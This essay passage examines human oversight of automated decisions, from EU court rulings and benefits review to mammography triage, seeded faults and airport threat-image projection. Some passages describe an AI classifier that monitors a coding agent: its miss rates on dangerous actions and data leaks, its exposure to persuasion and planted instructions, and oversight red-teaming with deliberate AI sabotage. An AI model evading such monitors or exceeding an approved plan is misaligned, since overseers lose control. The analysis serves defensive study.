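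The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant wanted to know how the agency had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

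The Court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the business receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

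The judgment makes it harder to pass off an automated decision as a human one. It looks at how much the final decision depends on the machine's output, and a bank employee who follows nearly every score adds little. But the Court did not say how strong the dependence must be, and a high rate of agreement alone cannot show whether it is strong enough. To show that officers do more than follow the drafts, an agency would need evidence of what they examine and what they do when a draft is wrong.

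Spatola cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich, who think the law's division between automated and human decisions is too simple, because automation bias can distort a decision that a person formally controls. Under the SCHUFA judgment, courts look beyond the formal division of labour, which partly addresses this objection. But they must still sort decisions into two groups, even though a reviewer's influence can lie anywhere between none and complete.

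### Reviewing every match in passenger data

European law requires individual human review most explicitly in the screening of air passengers. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send booking data such as names, routes and payment details to a national passenger information unit. The unit's software compares the data with police databases and with criteria meant to identify people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive.

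In June 2022, the Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. A person must individually review every automatic match before the unit passes it to the police or another authority. Member states must give reviewers clear rules for deciding whether a match is genuine and free of discrimination, and the unit must document the review so that others can check whether it was lawful. If the software and the reviewer disagree, authorities should, where appropriate, prefer the reviewer's result.

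The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change the screening criteria without human intervention. It reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the passenger may be unable to challenge the result effectively. It relied on human review partly because checks had shown that a substantial share of automatic matches were wrong.

Whether this much review is possible depends on the number of matches, not the number of passengers:

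reviewers needed = (passengers × share matched × time per match) ÷ working time per reviewer

Suppose a country screens 50 million passengers a year, and each reviewer works six hours a day, 220 days a year. The figures in the table are invented to show how the workload changes.

| Share of passengers matched | Matches a year | Reviewers needed at 10 minutes each | Reviewers needed at one hour each |
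|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50,000 | 6 | 38 |
| 0.5% | 250,000 | 32 | 189 |
| 2% | 1,000,000 | 126 | 758 |

Checking every passenger for ten minutes would take about 6,300 reviewers. If the software flags only one passenger in 200, a country needs 32, plus some extra for busy periods. A national police force could employ that many. The Court's rule can therefore be met, as long as the software flags a small share of passengers and each match takes minutes to check.

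The time needed depends on the kind of match. If a name resembles one on a wanted list, a reviewer can compare the date of birth or passport number, as long as the unit has them. But if the software flags a passenger because of an unusual route and a late cash booking, those facts may be correct and still have an innocent explanation that the booking data does not contain. An hour may not be enough to find it. The reviewer can confirm that the passenger meets the criteria, which the software has already established, but not that there is good reason to stop them.

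The job is harder because flights arrive unevenly. On some mornings, dozens land within an hour, and a confirmed match is much less useful after the passenger has left the airport. A unit staffed for the annual average would have to either review matches late or rush the reviews at those times.

Passenger screening is still better suited to human review than the benefits officer's queue. If one match in five is genuine, both kinds of match are common enough to keep a reviewer's attention, whereas only one benefits decision in 50 is faulty. But reviewing matches protects only the passengers whom the software wrongly flags. Nobody examines the passengers it clears, so the review does little to help the screening find criminals.

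### Green's critique and the moral crumple zone

The passenger data judgment treats human review as a reason to accept an intrusive system. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, disagrees with this reasoning. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined rules that restrict fully automated decisions, preserve officials' discretion or require meaningful human input. He argues that these rules rest on the assumption that people can reliably notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which research does not support.

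If that is true, the rules may do harm as well as fail. An agency that wants to use a flawed or controversial system can promise that an official will check its results. This reassures legislators and the public, and the agency adopts the system with its flaws. Without that promise, somebody might have asked whether the agency should use the system at all. The promise also lets the agency and the company that built the system blame the official who approved the result when the system refuses a valid claim.

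In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares workers in this position to a car's crumple zone, the part built to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and its makers, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a control room light suggested that it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators made serious mistakes and received much of the blame, but the display had misled them about the most important fact.

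A benefits officer with 500 decisions a day would be in a similar position. Her name is on each approval, while it is harder to identify the people who chose the system, set her target and decided what the screen shows. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

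Green proposes moving from human to institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that kind of decision and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives could then examine the justification and decide whether to approve it. This scales much better than reviewing each decision, because an agency has to justify a system only once, however many claims it processes.

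However, institutional review can become symbolic too. An agency could hire consultants to write a long justification that no legislator reads, and a parliament that had to approve hundreds of systems a year would have the same volume problem. It would also need to review approved systems again when circumstances change, since oversight that works at 50 claims a day may not work at 500.

How much of Green's argument holds depends on what would happen without the promise of human review. If legislators would otherwise have rejected the system, every mistake it makes results from that promise. If they would have approved it anyway, a weak reviewer does little harm and occasionally catches a mistake. We can rarely know which is the case, but the promise clearly has political appeal. Spatola says the human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American government, and names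 Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana as states building frameworks that include human review obligations.

This criticism applies less to the AI Act than to a rule that relies on a reviewer alone, because adding a person does not lower a system's risk category under the act, and Article 14 treats oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after the other requirements are applied. But the act lets deployers assign people to oversee a system without first measuring whether that oversight works at the planned volume, and Green would require that evidence.

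His claim that people cannot do the job is also too broad if it covers every kind of review. Officials who check passenger matches reject many of them, so they evidently do not approve everything. This does not prove that they reject the right ones, but it is a reason to judge each arrangement on its own evidence. His argument is strongest where one person must approve a very large number of mostly correct decisions.

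### Contestability, dignity and a responsible person

Human review could be worth having even if it prevents few errors. People affected by a decision may want someone they can argue with, who will consider their individual case and answer for the result.

Being able to argue with a person matters because software uses only the information it was built to use. A tenant may have lost her payslips in a flood, or be paying rent for a sister in hospital. A human officer can listen, ask a question nobody anticipated and change the decision. This justifies a good appeal process, but it doesn't justify having an officer sign every draft. If 5% of claimants contest their decisions, the agency gets 25 appeals a day, and one officer can spend almost 17 minutes on each, compared with the 50 seconds each claimant gets now.

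Appeals miss people who don't know that the decision was wrong or don't feel able to challenge it, and these may be the people who most need help. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. That notice is useful, but it doesn't identify mistakes in the decision. An agency that relied on appeals would still need another way to find errors in decisions that nobody contests.

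The argument from dignity is that making an important decision about a person without anyone considering them treats them as an item to be processed. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson develop a version of it in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy the people who judge others should be liable to judgment themselves. A judge can imagine being on trial and could one day be tried, but neither is true of a machine, however accurate it is.

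This argument seems strong for a prison sentence and weaker for a housing payment. Many tenants would probably prefer a correct payment tomorrow to a human decision in three months. The argument also requires the person to actually judge the case. An officer who reads a summary for 50 seconds has not considered the tenant as an individual, and a letter implying that she has is misleading. In this case, review in name only seems worse than openly automating the decision, because the tenant gets neither human attention nor the truth about who decided.

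The agency could reserve human review for the decisions where it matters most, such as refusals. If 100 of the 500 daily decisions are refusals, spending eight minutes on each takes a little over 13 hours. Three officers could do that with time to spare, while reviewing everything would take eleven or twelve. Tenants who are awarded too little would not get a review, but no claim would be refused without a person looking at it.

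That leaves the need for someone to answer for the decision. A computer cannot resign, apologise or explain itself to a tribunal, so it seems reasonable to want a named person to be responsible. But the benefits officer is the wrong person if she had no realistic chance of finding the fault. Making her answerable creates the crumple zone that Elish describes and gives her managers less reason to fix the problem.

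The manager who raised her load from 50 decisions a day to 500 had more control over the outcome than she did. He could have hired more officers, kept some claims out of the system or told claimants that nobody would examine their files. Article 26 already places its duties on the deploying organisation rather than on the individual reviewer. A law could also require the organisation to publish how long reviewers spend on each decision and to name the person who sets the caseload, who could then be held responsible for the 500 daily decisions without having to read them all.

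## What works better than asking people to check everything?

The manager could also ask the benefits officer to review only 50 of the 500 decisions, which would again give her eight minutes for each. He would then have to decide which 50 she sees and what happens to the other 450.

### Reviewing a random sample

Suppose software randomly picks the 50 drafts she examines each day. In a month of 20 working days, she examines 1,000. If 2% of the system's drafts are faulty, about 20 of those will be. If she recognises them all, the agency can estimate the fault rate to within about one percentage point. This precision depends on how many drafts she examines and hardly at all on how many the system produces. An agency that makes a million decisions a month could estimate its fault rate nearly as precisely from a sample of 1,000, so sampling works far better than full review as volume grows.

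A sample can also show trends and common kinds of fault. If the fault rate doubled, the next month's sample would contain about 40 faulty drafts instead of 20, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Because the officer has time to work out what went wrong, she may notice that the system keeps misreading the accounts of self-employed tenants. The agency can then correct the system and reopen similar claims, including those outside the sample.

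Until it does, the 450 unexamined decisions go out with their faults. The agency could prevent some of this harm by copying factories that inspect a few items from each batch before shipping it. It would hold each day's 500 decisions overnight and release them only if the officer found fewer than five faults in her 50. At the usual fault rate of 2%, this rule would stop a batch about once in 300 working days. If the system broke down and 20% of drafts were faulty, the rule would stop the batch 98% of the time. But if the fault rate only doubled to 4%, it would stop just one batch in 20, so the agency would still need the monthly figures.

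Sampling works badly for rare faults. If the officer examines n drafts:

chance that at least one contains the fault = 1 − (1 − fault rate)ⁿ

She has to examine about 30,000 drafts to have a 95% chance of including at least one with a fault that occurs once in 10,000. (This is roughly three divided by the fault rate.) That would take her 600 working days, during which the system would make 300,000 decisions, about 30 of them with this fault. If she notices the fault only half the time, she needs about 60,000 drafts for the same chance of catching it.

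The shortcut also shows that a clean sample can't rule out rare faults. If she examined 10,000 drafts and found no faults, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 10,000. If an organisation's AI system writes a million documents a day, that rate would mean 300 faulty ones a day. This may be acceptable if the fault is a misspelt name, but not if an AI agent deletes a customer's records. To prevent rare disasters, an organisation has to block them in advance or find the risky items before they go out.

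### One reader or two: the MASAI trial

Triage means sorting items by risk so that people spend their time where faults are most likely. The best evidence that it can work comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in southern Sweden. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), because one alone misses more cancers. MASAI tested whether software could identify which mammograms need a second reader.

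*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the whole trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either the usual two readers or screening with AI support. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each woman's scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read scans that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also marked suspicious spots on scans that scored 8 or more, but radiologists were told to examine each scan themselves before turning the marks on.

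| | AI support | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44.2% fewer readings, a difference of about 970 hours of work at 50 readings an hour. They found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with almost the same number of false alarms.

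Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, so finding more cancers isn't always better. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening but before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI. The trial aimed to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%. The results make an increase of more than 18% unlikely, so AI support narrowly met that standard.

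ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* announced this result as a 12% reduction. That is the difference between the two groups, but it may well be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for the hit rate, which doctors call sensitivity. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, if one counts interval cancers as misses.

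These rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Screening with AI support therefore found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Most of the additional cancers might have been found at the next screening or later, in which case finding them early could help, or they might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues give some reason for optimism, reporting that most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours and that the low-grade early cancers that raise the most concern about unnecessary treatment did not increase. Later screening rounds should provide more evidence.

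### Why triage worked for mammograms

The software's scores were very informative. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, give a breakdown for the first 39,996 women in the AI group, of whom 306 had no score:

| Risk score | Scans | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 scans | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
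| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 | One |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 | One |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 | Two |

The 7% of scans with the highest score contained 85% of the cancers that screening found. The researchers had good reason to expect this because they knew roughly how common cancer is among women who attend screening, and earlier studies had tested the same software on old scans with known outcomes. In those studies, 87–90% of the cancers found at screening were in scans that scored 10.

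Triage probably also made the high-risk scans easier to read well, because cancer was less rare among them. Overall, one scan in 164 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in 14 among those with a score of 10. Lång and colleagues let the radiologists see the scores, hoping they would miss fewer cancers in scans they knew to be high-risk and raise fewer false alarms over the others.

The radiologists were also well trained, and they made the final decision. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years' experience, and nobody with less than two years' experience could read a scan alone. They had instructions to call back every woman in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 38.9% of these women, so they were clearly not just approving what the software proposed.

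At 50 scans an hour, a radiologist spends 72 seconds on each, not much longer than the benefits officer's 50 seconds. But the radiologist has all the relevant images on the screen and years of practice at reading them, while the officer has to open and compare several documents.

Biopsies and the regional cancer registry later revealed many of the mistakes, but the benefits agency has no such registry. If it wrongly refuses a tenant who doesn't appeal, there may never be a record of the error. Without those records, the agency cannot train its software to identify risky claims, and its managers cannot tell whether triage works.

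MASAI had some limitations. It used one AI product and one make of scanner, and a single Swedish unit read all the scans. The radiologists knew which group each scan belonged to. In the AI group, the AI both triaged and marked the scans, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

More importantly for other kinds of oversight, a radiologist still read every scan. If nobody had read those with scores from 1 to 7, the unit would have saved about two thirds of the remaining readings but missed six of the 244 cancers in the table. An agency that leaves its low-risk claims unread goes further than MASAI did, so it needs its own evidence that this is safe.

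Triage fails when faulty items get low scores. With AI support, radiologists found more cancers of most types, but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40). This difference may be due to chance. But if the software consistently gave a type of tumour low scores, those scans would not get a second reader.

Suppose the benefits agency has software that ranks its 500 daily drafts, and the officer spends eight minutes on each of the 50 riskiest. If these contain 85% of the day's ten faults and she catches 80% of those, she finds about seven, compared with two when she rushes through everything. Even with much worse software, she would catch more than two as long as the 50 drafts contained over a quarter of the faults. But the agency has to find out whether they do, so she should spend some of her time on a random sample of the drafts the software ranked as safe.

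### A classifier that approves commands

An organisation can also let software make most of the individual decisions. Claude Code's auto mode does this with the classifier described earlier, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. Auto mode doesn't check actions that can do little damage, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, where the developer can undo the change. The classifier examines the rest in two stages. A fast stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower stage reasons through the same information before deciding.

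The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. It does not see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to classify a dangerous action as safe. It also doesn't see the files and web pages the agent has read, since an attacker may have planted instructions in them.

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone dangerously beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

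| | Sound actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage eliminates about 95% of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through, which is the usual trade-off when a detector becomes stricter. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In the later experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier missed 11%.

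Unlike an alert queue, this design takes up almost none of a person's time with false alarms. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. It stops and hands over to a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the classifier would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and 40 safe ones. If staff had to investigate those 48 blocks, they might soon stop taking them seriously, because five in six would be mistaken. The agent, however, can respond to a mistaken block by trying again.

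In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the program's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be worse for someone who carefully checks every action, and does not recommend it in place of careful review of critical infrastructure. That seems right, but the experiment with testers suggests that few people check that carefully for long.

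### AI critics

Software can also point out possible faults and leave the decision to a person. The marks in MASAI worked this way, although the trial did not measure their effect separately. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) tested the idea with a model trained to critique AI-written code. Reviewers who used the model caught more bugs than reviewers working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did by itself.

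A critic gives the reviewer a specific claim to check, such as "the draft uses last year's rent limit", so she doesn't have to search a whole document for a fault that probably isn't there. Checking the claim may take a minute, even if finding the problem unaided would have taken ten.

A reviewer who reads the critique may overlook whatever the critic doesn't mention, as happened in the prescribing experiment. She could examine the document first, as the radiologists did before seeing the marks, but this uses up some of the time the critic saved. Answering first also did not help the physicians who used the heart-sound tool.

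### Shared errors and who checks the checker

A machine checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose half the faults in the agency's drafts come from misread payslips and half from an outdated rent rule that the drafting system learned in training. If the checker is a similar model, it may have learned the same rule. It might then catch 90% of the misread payslips but none of the rent errors, which is 45% of all faults. If the agency tested the checker only on payslips, the agency would believe it caught 90% of all faults.

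Auto mode may have this problem, because one Claude model judges the actions of another. Hiding the agent's explanations from the judging model stops the agent from persuading it, but doesn't help if both models misread the user's request in the same way. The misses that Anthropic describes look like shared misreadings, since the judging model thought the user had agreed and the agent presumably did too.

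Reviewers are less likely to make the same errors when they work differently and judge independently. In the Swedish screening study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI system read each mammogram, and the radiologists didn't know what the AI had found. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a scan that the AI scored above a set threshold went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The three readers together did better than the conventional method. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports that one radiologist with AI, and AI alone, each did about as well as two radiologists.

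For benefits decisions, an ordinary program that compares the income in the draft with the payslips may be a better second check than another language model. It can check only a few things, but a fluent explanation won't affect its result.

Somebody also has to review the checker's decisions, but this need not lead to an endless chain of reviewers, because each step can involve much less work than the last. Nobody can read all 10,000 actions in Anthropic's test, but one person could read the 40 false alarms in an afternoon, along with a random sample of the actions the classifier allowed. If dangerous actions are rare, though, the sample will contain few or none, and measuring what share of them the classifier misses could require reading tens of thousands of actions.

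Anthropic instead collected its 52 real cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. This is a sensible way to find examples, but it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If the classifier tends to miss the same actions that people miss, its real miss rate is higher than 17%. An organisation therefore also needs evidence from outside the review process, such as complaints, appeals and accidents.

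### Fewer and better decisions

If software handles the routine items, people can concentrate on the decisions that deserve their attention. Mitchell and colleagues list several ways to arrange this for AI agents. An organisation can specify what the agent may do without permission, require explicit approval before consequential steps, or let the agent finish a logical unit of work and show all its changes together. Mitchell and colleagues based these proposals on earlier research on automation and did not test them.

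Claude Code users reject far more plans than commands, which gives some support for asking people to approve plans instead of single steps. But approving a plan gives people control only if the agent follows it. A developer may approve a plan to tidy up a database and never learn that the agent also deleted a table. The software should therefore stop the agent before it does anything outside the plan and ask the person again.

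People have to approve fewer actions in advance if those actions can be undone. For example, an agent can move files to a folder where they stay for 30 days instead of deleting them, or work on a copy of a database. A reviewer can then check the result and undo it if necessary. This works only if someone notices the mistake before the change becomes permanent, and it doesn't help with actions that cannot be undone, such as publishing a customer's address.

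A cap on the number of claims each officer handles protects the time available for each decision. But without a plan for the claims above the cap, managers will be tempted to raise it whenever a backlog builds up.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long-running work. Breaks restored performance in Mackworth's clock test, but they reduce capacity. If the officer rests for ten minutes in every hour, she can review about 42 claims a day instead of 50. If she catches 70% of the faults in the claims she reviews without breaks, she would have to catch 84% with them to find as many in total. That improvement is possible late in a long shift but unlikely in the first hour, so it might be better to schedule more breaks later in the day.

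Mitchell and colleagues add that the overseer should not benefit from approving the output. A developer who supervises a coding agent does benefit, because she wants to finish the task. Small teams may find this hard to avoid, but a company could at least have someone else approve the few actions that could do serious damage.

### Three months with a learning assistant

Reducing the number of decisions does not make the work interesting. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month study of eight university tutors who oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five of the assistant's conversations a week and write feedback on how it should have behaved.

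The tutors found the workload manageable and had plenty of freedom in how they did the work, but they called it tedious and "like a chore". They didn't know whether their feedback changed anything, and they felt cut off from the students they were meant to help.

In week nine, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with one another, message students and receive comments on their feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier feedback to rewrite the assistant's instructions, mainly to keep its explanations short and have it give away less in its hints.

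The tutors most valued the filter, which let them choose what to review, and the sharing feature, which gave them a sense of community. They still doubted that their reviews had much effect, and reasonably so, since their feedback had changed the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface cannot make up for overseers being unable to see how their actions affect what happens next.

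The tutors also gave contradictory feedback, because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. One tutor realised they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. An interface can show reviewers where they disagree, but someone with authority over the system has to set the standard. Without a standard, nobody can tell how many faults a reviewer missed.

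The study had only eight participants, who used the new interface for about three weeks, and it measured how the work felt rather than how many faults the tutors caught. The filter might make some kinds of oversight worse. If reviewers pick the conversations they find most interesting, they can't estimate how often the assistant goes wrong, because their sample isn't random. They could use the filter for part of their work and review randomly chosen conversations for the rest.

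Tutors also suggested grouping similar conversations so that they could write feedback once for the whole group. This would save time and might reveal patterns. But tutors would then rely on software to group the conversations, and they could miss an unusual fault in a conversation grouped with ordinary ones.

### What the delay costs

Many of these measures slow the system down, and speed is often why an organisation bought it. If an agent could finish a task in an hour but has to wait for a person's approval at every step, the user might as well do the work herself.

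The delay depends mainly on how many actions have to wait for approval. Suppose the agent takes 100 actions in that hour and a person needs two minutes to consider each one. Approving all of them adds 200 minutes, so the task takes more than four times as long. If only three actions are hard to undo and the agent waits for approval only on those, the delay is six minutes. It may be much longer if the person is in a meeting or asleep, but the agent can often work on other parts of the task while it waits.

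How much a delay matters also varies between uses. Holding housing decisions overnight makes each tenant wait an extra day, which matters little if a decision used to take weeks. A bank that blocks fraudulent payments can't wait overnight, so it has to set limits in advance, as stock exchanges do with trading halts. In MASAI, the radiologists did less work and found more cancers, which shows that better oversight does not always take more time.

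The objection is most convincing when people can avoid the delay. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to prevent overreliance on AI. Some Claude Code users already turn off permission checks. A company that requires a pause before every command may therefore get less oversight than one that requires it only before the three actions that matter, because more of its developers will turn the pauses off.

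## How can one test whether oversight works?

An agency that introduces sampling, triage or extra breaks needs to find out whether its officers now catch more faults. Its review software probably already records how often officers approve or change a draft, how long they take and how many drafts they finish. But all of these figures can look the same whether the officers check properly or hardly at all.

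### Approval rates and overrides

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Two benefits officers who each review 1,000 drafts, 25 of them faulty, could both match that rate by approving 970. One might read every file, while the other rejects 30 drafts more or less at random without reading any.

| | Careful officer | Officer who clicks blindly |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts rejected | 23 | 1 |
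| Sound drafts rejected | 7 | 29 |
| Faulty drafts approved | 2 | 24 |
| Sound drafts approved | 968 | 946 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Hit rate | 92% | 4% |

An approval rate becomes more useful if the agency also knows roughly how many drafts are faulty, for example from a random sample. An officer cannot catch more faults than she rejects drafts, so:

highest possible hit rate = share of drafts rejected ÷ fault rate

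If a reviewer rejects 3% of drafts and 5% are faulty, she catches at most 60% of the faulty ones, even if all her rejections are right.

A high rate of agreement is also a good reason to look more closely. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises advice from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator. The regulator says organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output.

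Override rates have the same weakness, especially when they change. Suppose an officer used to change 30 of every 1,000 drafts and now changes ten, seven of them rightly. She misses one mistake if the system has improved and now makes only eight per 1,000 drafts, but 18 if it still makes 25. Checking her ten changes wouldn't show which is true, since seven are right and three are wrong in both cases.

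The changes can still show what the system gets wrong if officers write down their reasons. The ICO's *Human review* advises organisations to log when a reviewer challenges or overrides an automated decision and what the reviewer considered. If most of an officer's notes mention self-employed tenants, the agency knows to look for the cause in how the system handles them.

### Time per item and completed reviews

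An officer who averages 50 seconds over 500 decisions may rush through all of them, or she may spend 15 seconds on each of 460 simple claims and more than seven and a half minutes on each of the other 40. If she chooses those 40 well, she will catch far more faults in the same total time. So the agency should look at how her time varies between claims as well as the average.

Recorded time is better evidence that a review did not happen than that it did. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, but an officer may leave a file open for eight minutes without reading it.

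Counts of completed reviews are even less informative. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruitment example in which a manager "rubber-stamped" the rejection of candidates with low automated scores. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, although successful candidates in the same process may get proper consideration. If a manager reads 100 of 1,000 applications and rejects the other 900 with a click, the log shows 1,000 human decisions, the same as if the manager had read them all. The count is mainly useful when it falls short of 1,000, because then some applications had no reviewer.

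### Planting known errors

An organisation can measure the hit rate more directly by planting errors, known as seeded faults, among the real items and counting how many its reviewers catch.

The agency first has to choose realistic errors. The best ones are probably copies of mistakes the system has made, which the agency can collect from appeals and random samples. It should include each type of error roughly as often as it occurs, since reviewers who catch every misspelt name may still miss most of the misapplied rent rules. Two specialists should also agree that each planted draft is wrong, because otherwise an officer who correctly approves a draft may be marked as having missed an error.

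Software then mixes the planted drafts into the ordinary queue at random, at a rate that the agency knows but doesn't tell the officers. If an officer reviews 50 drafts a day and one of them is planted, planted drafts would make up 2% of her work, and she would see 50 of them in ten working weeks.

If the reviewer approves a planted draft, it must not reach a tenant. The agency can base planted drafts on closed claims, with names and addresses changed, and have the software intercept them after she decides. It should test the interception before planting any drafts. Anthropic's dangerous commands didn't need this precaution because they existed only as text on the screen.

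Finally, the agency calculates:

hit rate = planted faults caught ÷ planted faults

If officers catch 40 of 50 seeded faults, their hit rate is 80%, but with such a small sample the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. If they caught only 33 of the next 50, the drop could still be due to chance. With 160 of 200, the interval would narrow to between 74% and 85%. A large team can collect 200 results in a few weeks, but a single officer would need most of a year, so seeded faults are better for judging a review process than for ranking individuals.

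The agency also has to count how many sound drafts the officers reject. An officer who rejected everything would catch all 50 planted faults.

The ICO suggests a version of this method, which it calls "mystery shopping", as one option for human review. It involves giving reviewers deliberately misleading information. For AI companies, Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and others called oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage experiments and checks whether the company's usual oversight catches the attempt. They note that the proposal focuses on automated monitoring, so it would not necessarily test the people involved.

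### Threat-image projection at airports

Airports have used seeded faults for years. In threat-image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and the security officer checking the bag has to find it. The system records whether the officer finds the item and gives feedback, which officers rarely get from real threats because there are so few.

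In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) cite studies in which screeners found about 80% or 90% of projected items. At the European airport where they collected their own images, screeners found 88%. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

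These figures probably overstate how well screeners find real threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. The sample deliberately included extra misses, and after correcting for this, they found that 34% of images looked unrealistic. Some items seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or lay at an odd angle to the objects around them. Others were where no attacker would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Among images of loose items in a tray, 65% looked unrealistic, compared with 8% of images of bags.

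An unrealistic image is usually easier to spot. A screener might also learn to look for flaws in the images instead of weapons, and would then score well while getting worse at finding real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider the method useful, because about two thirds of the images looked realistic and screeners who do better on projected threats also do better on a separate certification test. It seems safer to use the scores to compare screeners than to estimate how many real weapons get through.

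Officers might also recognise planted drafts because the claimant has no earlier correspondence, the tenancy agreement looks familiar or a suspicious draft always arrives on Monday morning. An agency can check for this by asking officers which drafts they think are planted. If they guess much better than chance before they have found the fault, the hit rate overstates how well they catch faults in real drafts.

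Airports also project threats to make threats more common, because people find common targets more easily than rare ones. If an agency plants faults all year, the higher fault rate is part of officers' normal work, so it helps them and doesn't distort the measurement much. But if the agency plants faults for a month and then stops, the hit rate will probably fall afterwards.

Planted errors raise the fault rate proportionally more when the system makes fewer mistakes. If 2% of an officer's 50 daily drafts are wrong, planting one faulty draft a day doubles the number of faults she sees. If only one draft in 1,000 is wrong, it makes faults about 20 times as common. The agency could plant errors at different rates for different officers to see how quickly the hit rate falls as faults become rarer.

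### When the test itself is unreliable

The United States also uses threat-image projection. According to GAO's *Aviation Security*, a report by the office that audits American federal agencies, managers at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) must check screeners' scores every month and arrange more training for those who score below a target. The TSA has also run roughly 6,500 covert tests a year in which role players try to carry prohibited items through a checkpoint.

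Covert tests avoid the problem of artificial images because the item in the bag is real. However, according to GAO, an independent contractor's tests indicated that the TSA's own covert tests had probably overstated screeners' performance. Between 2009 and 2014, some airports also failed to report test results, although TSA policy required them to. If those airports were worse than average, a national figure would overstate performance even if each test was fair.

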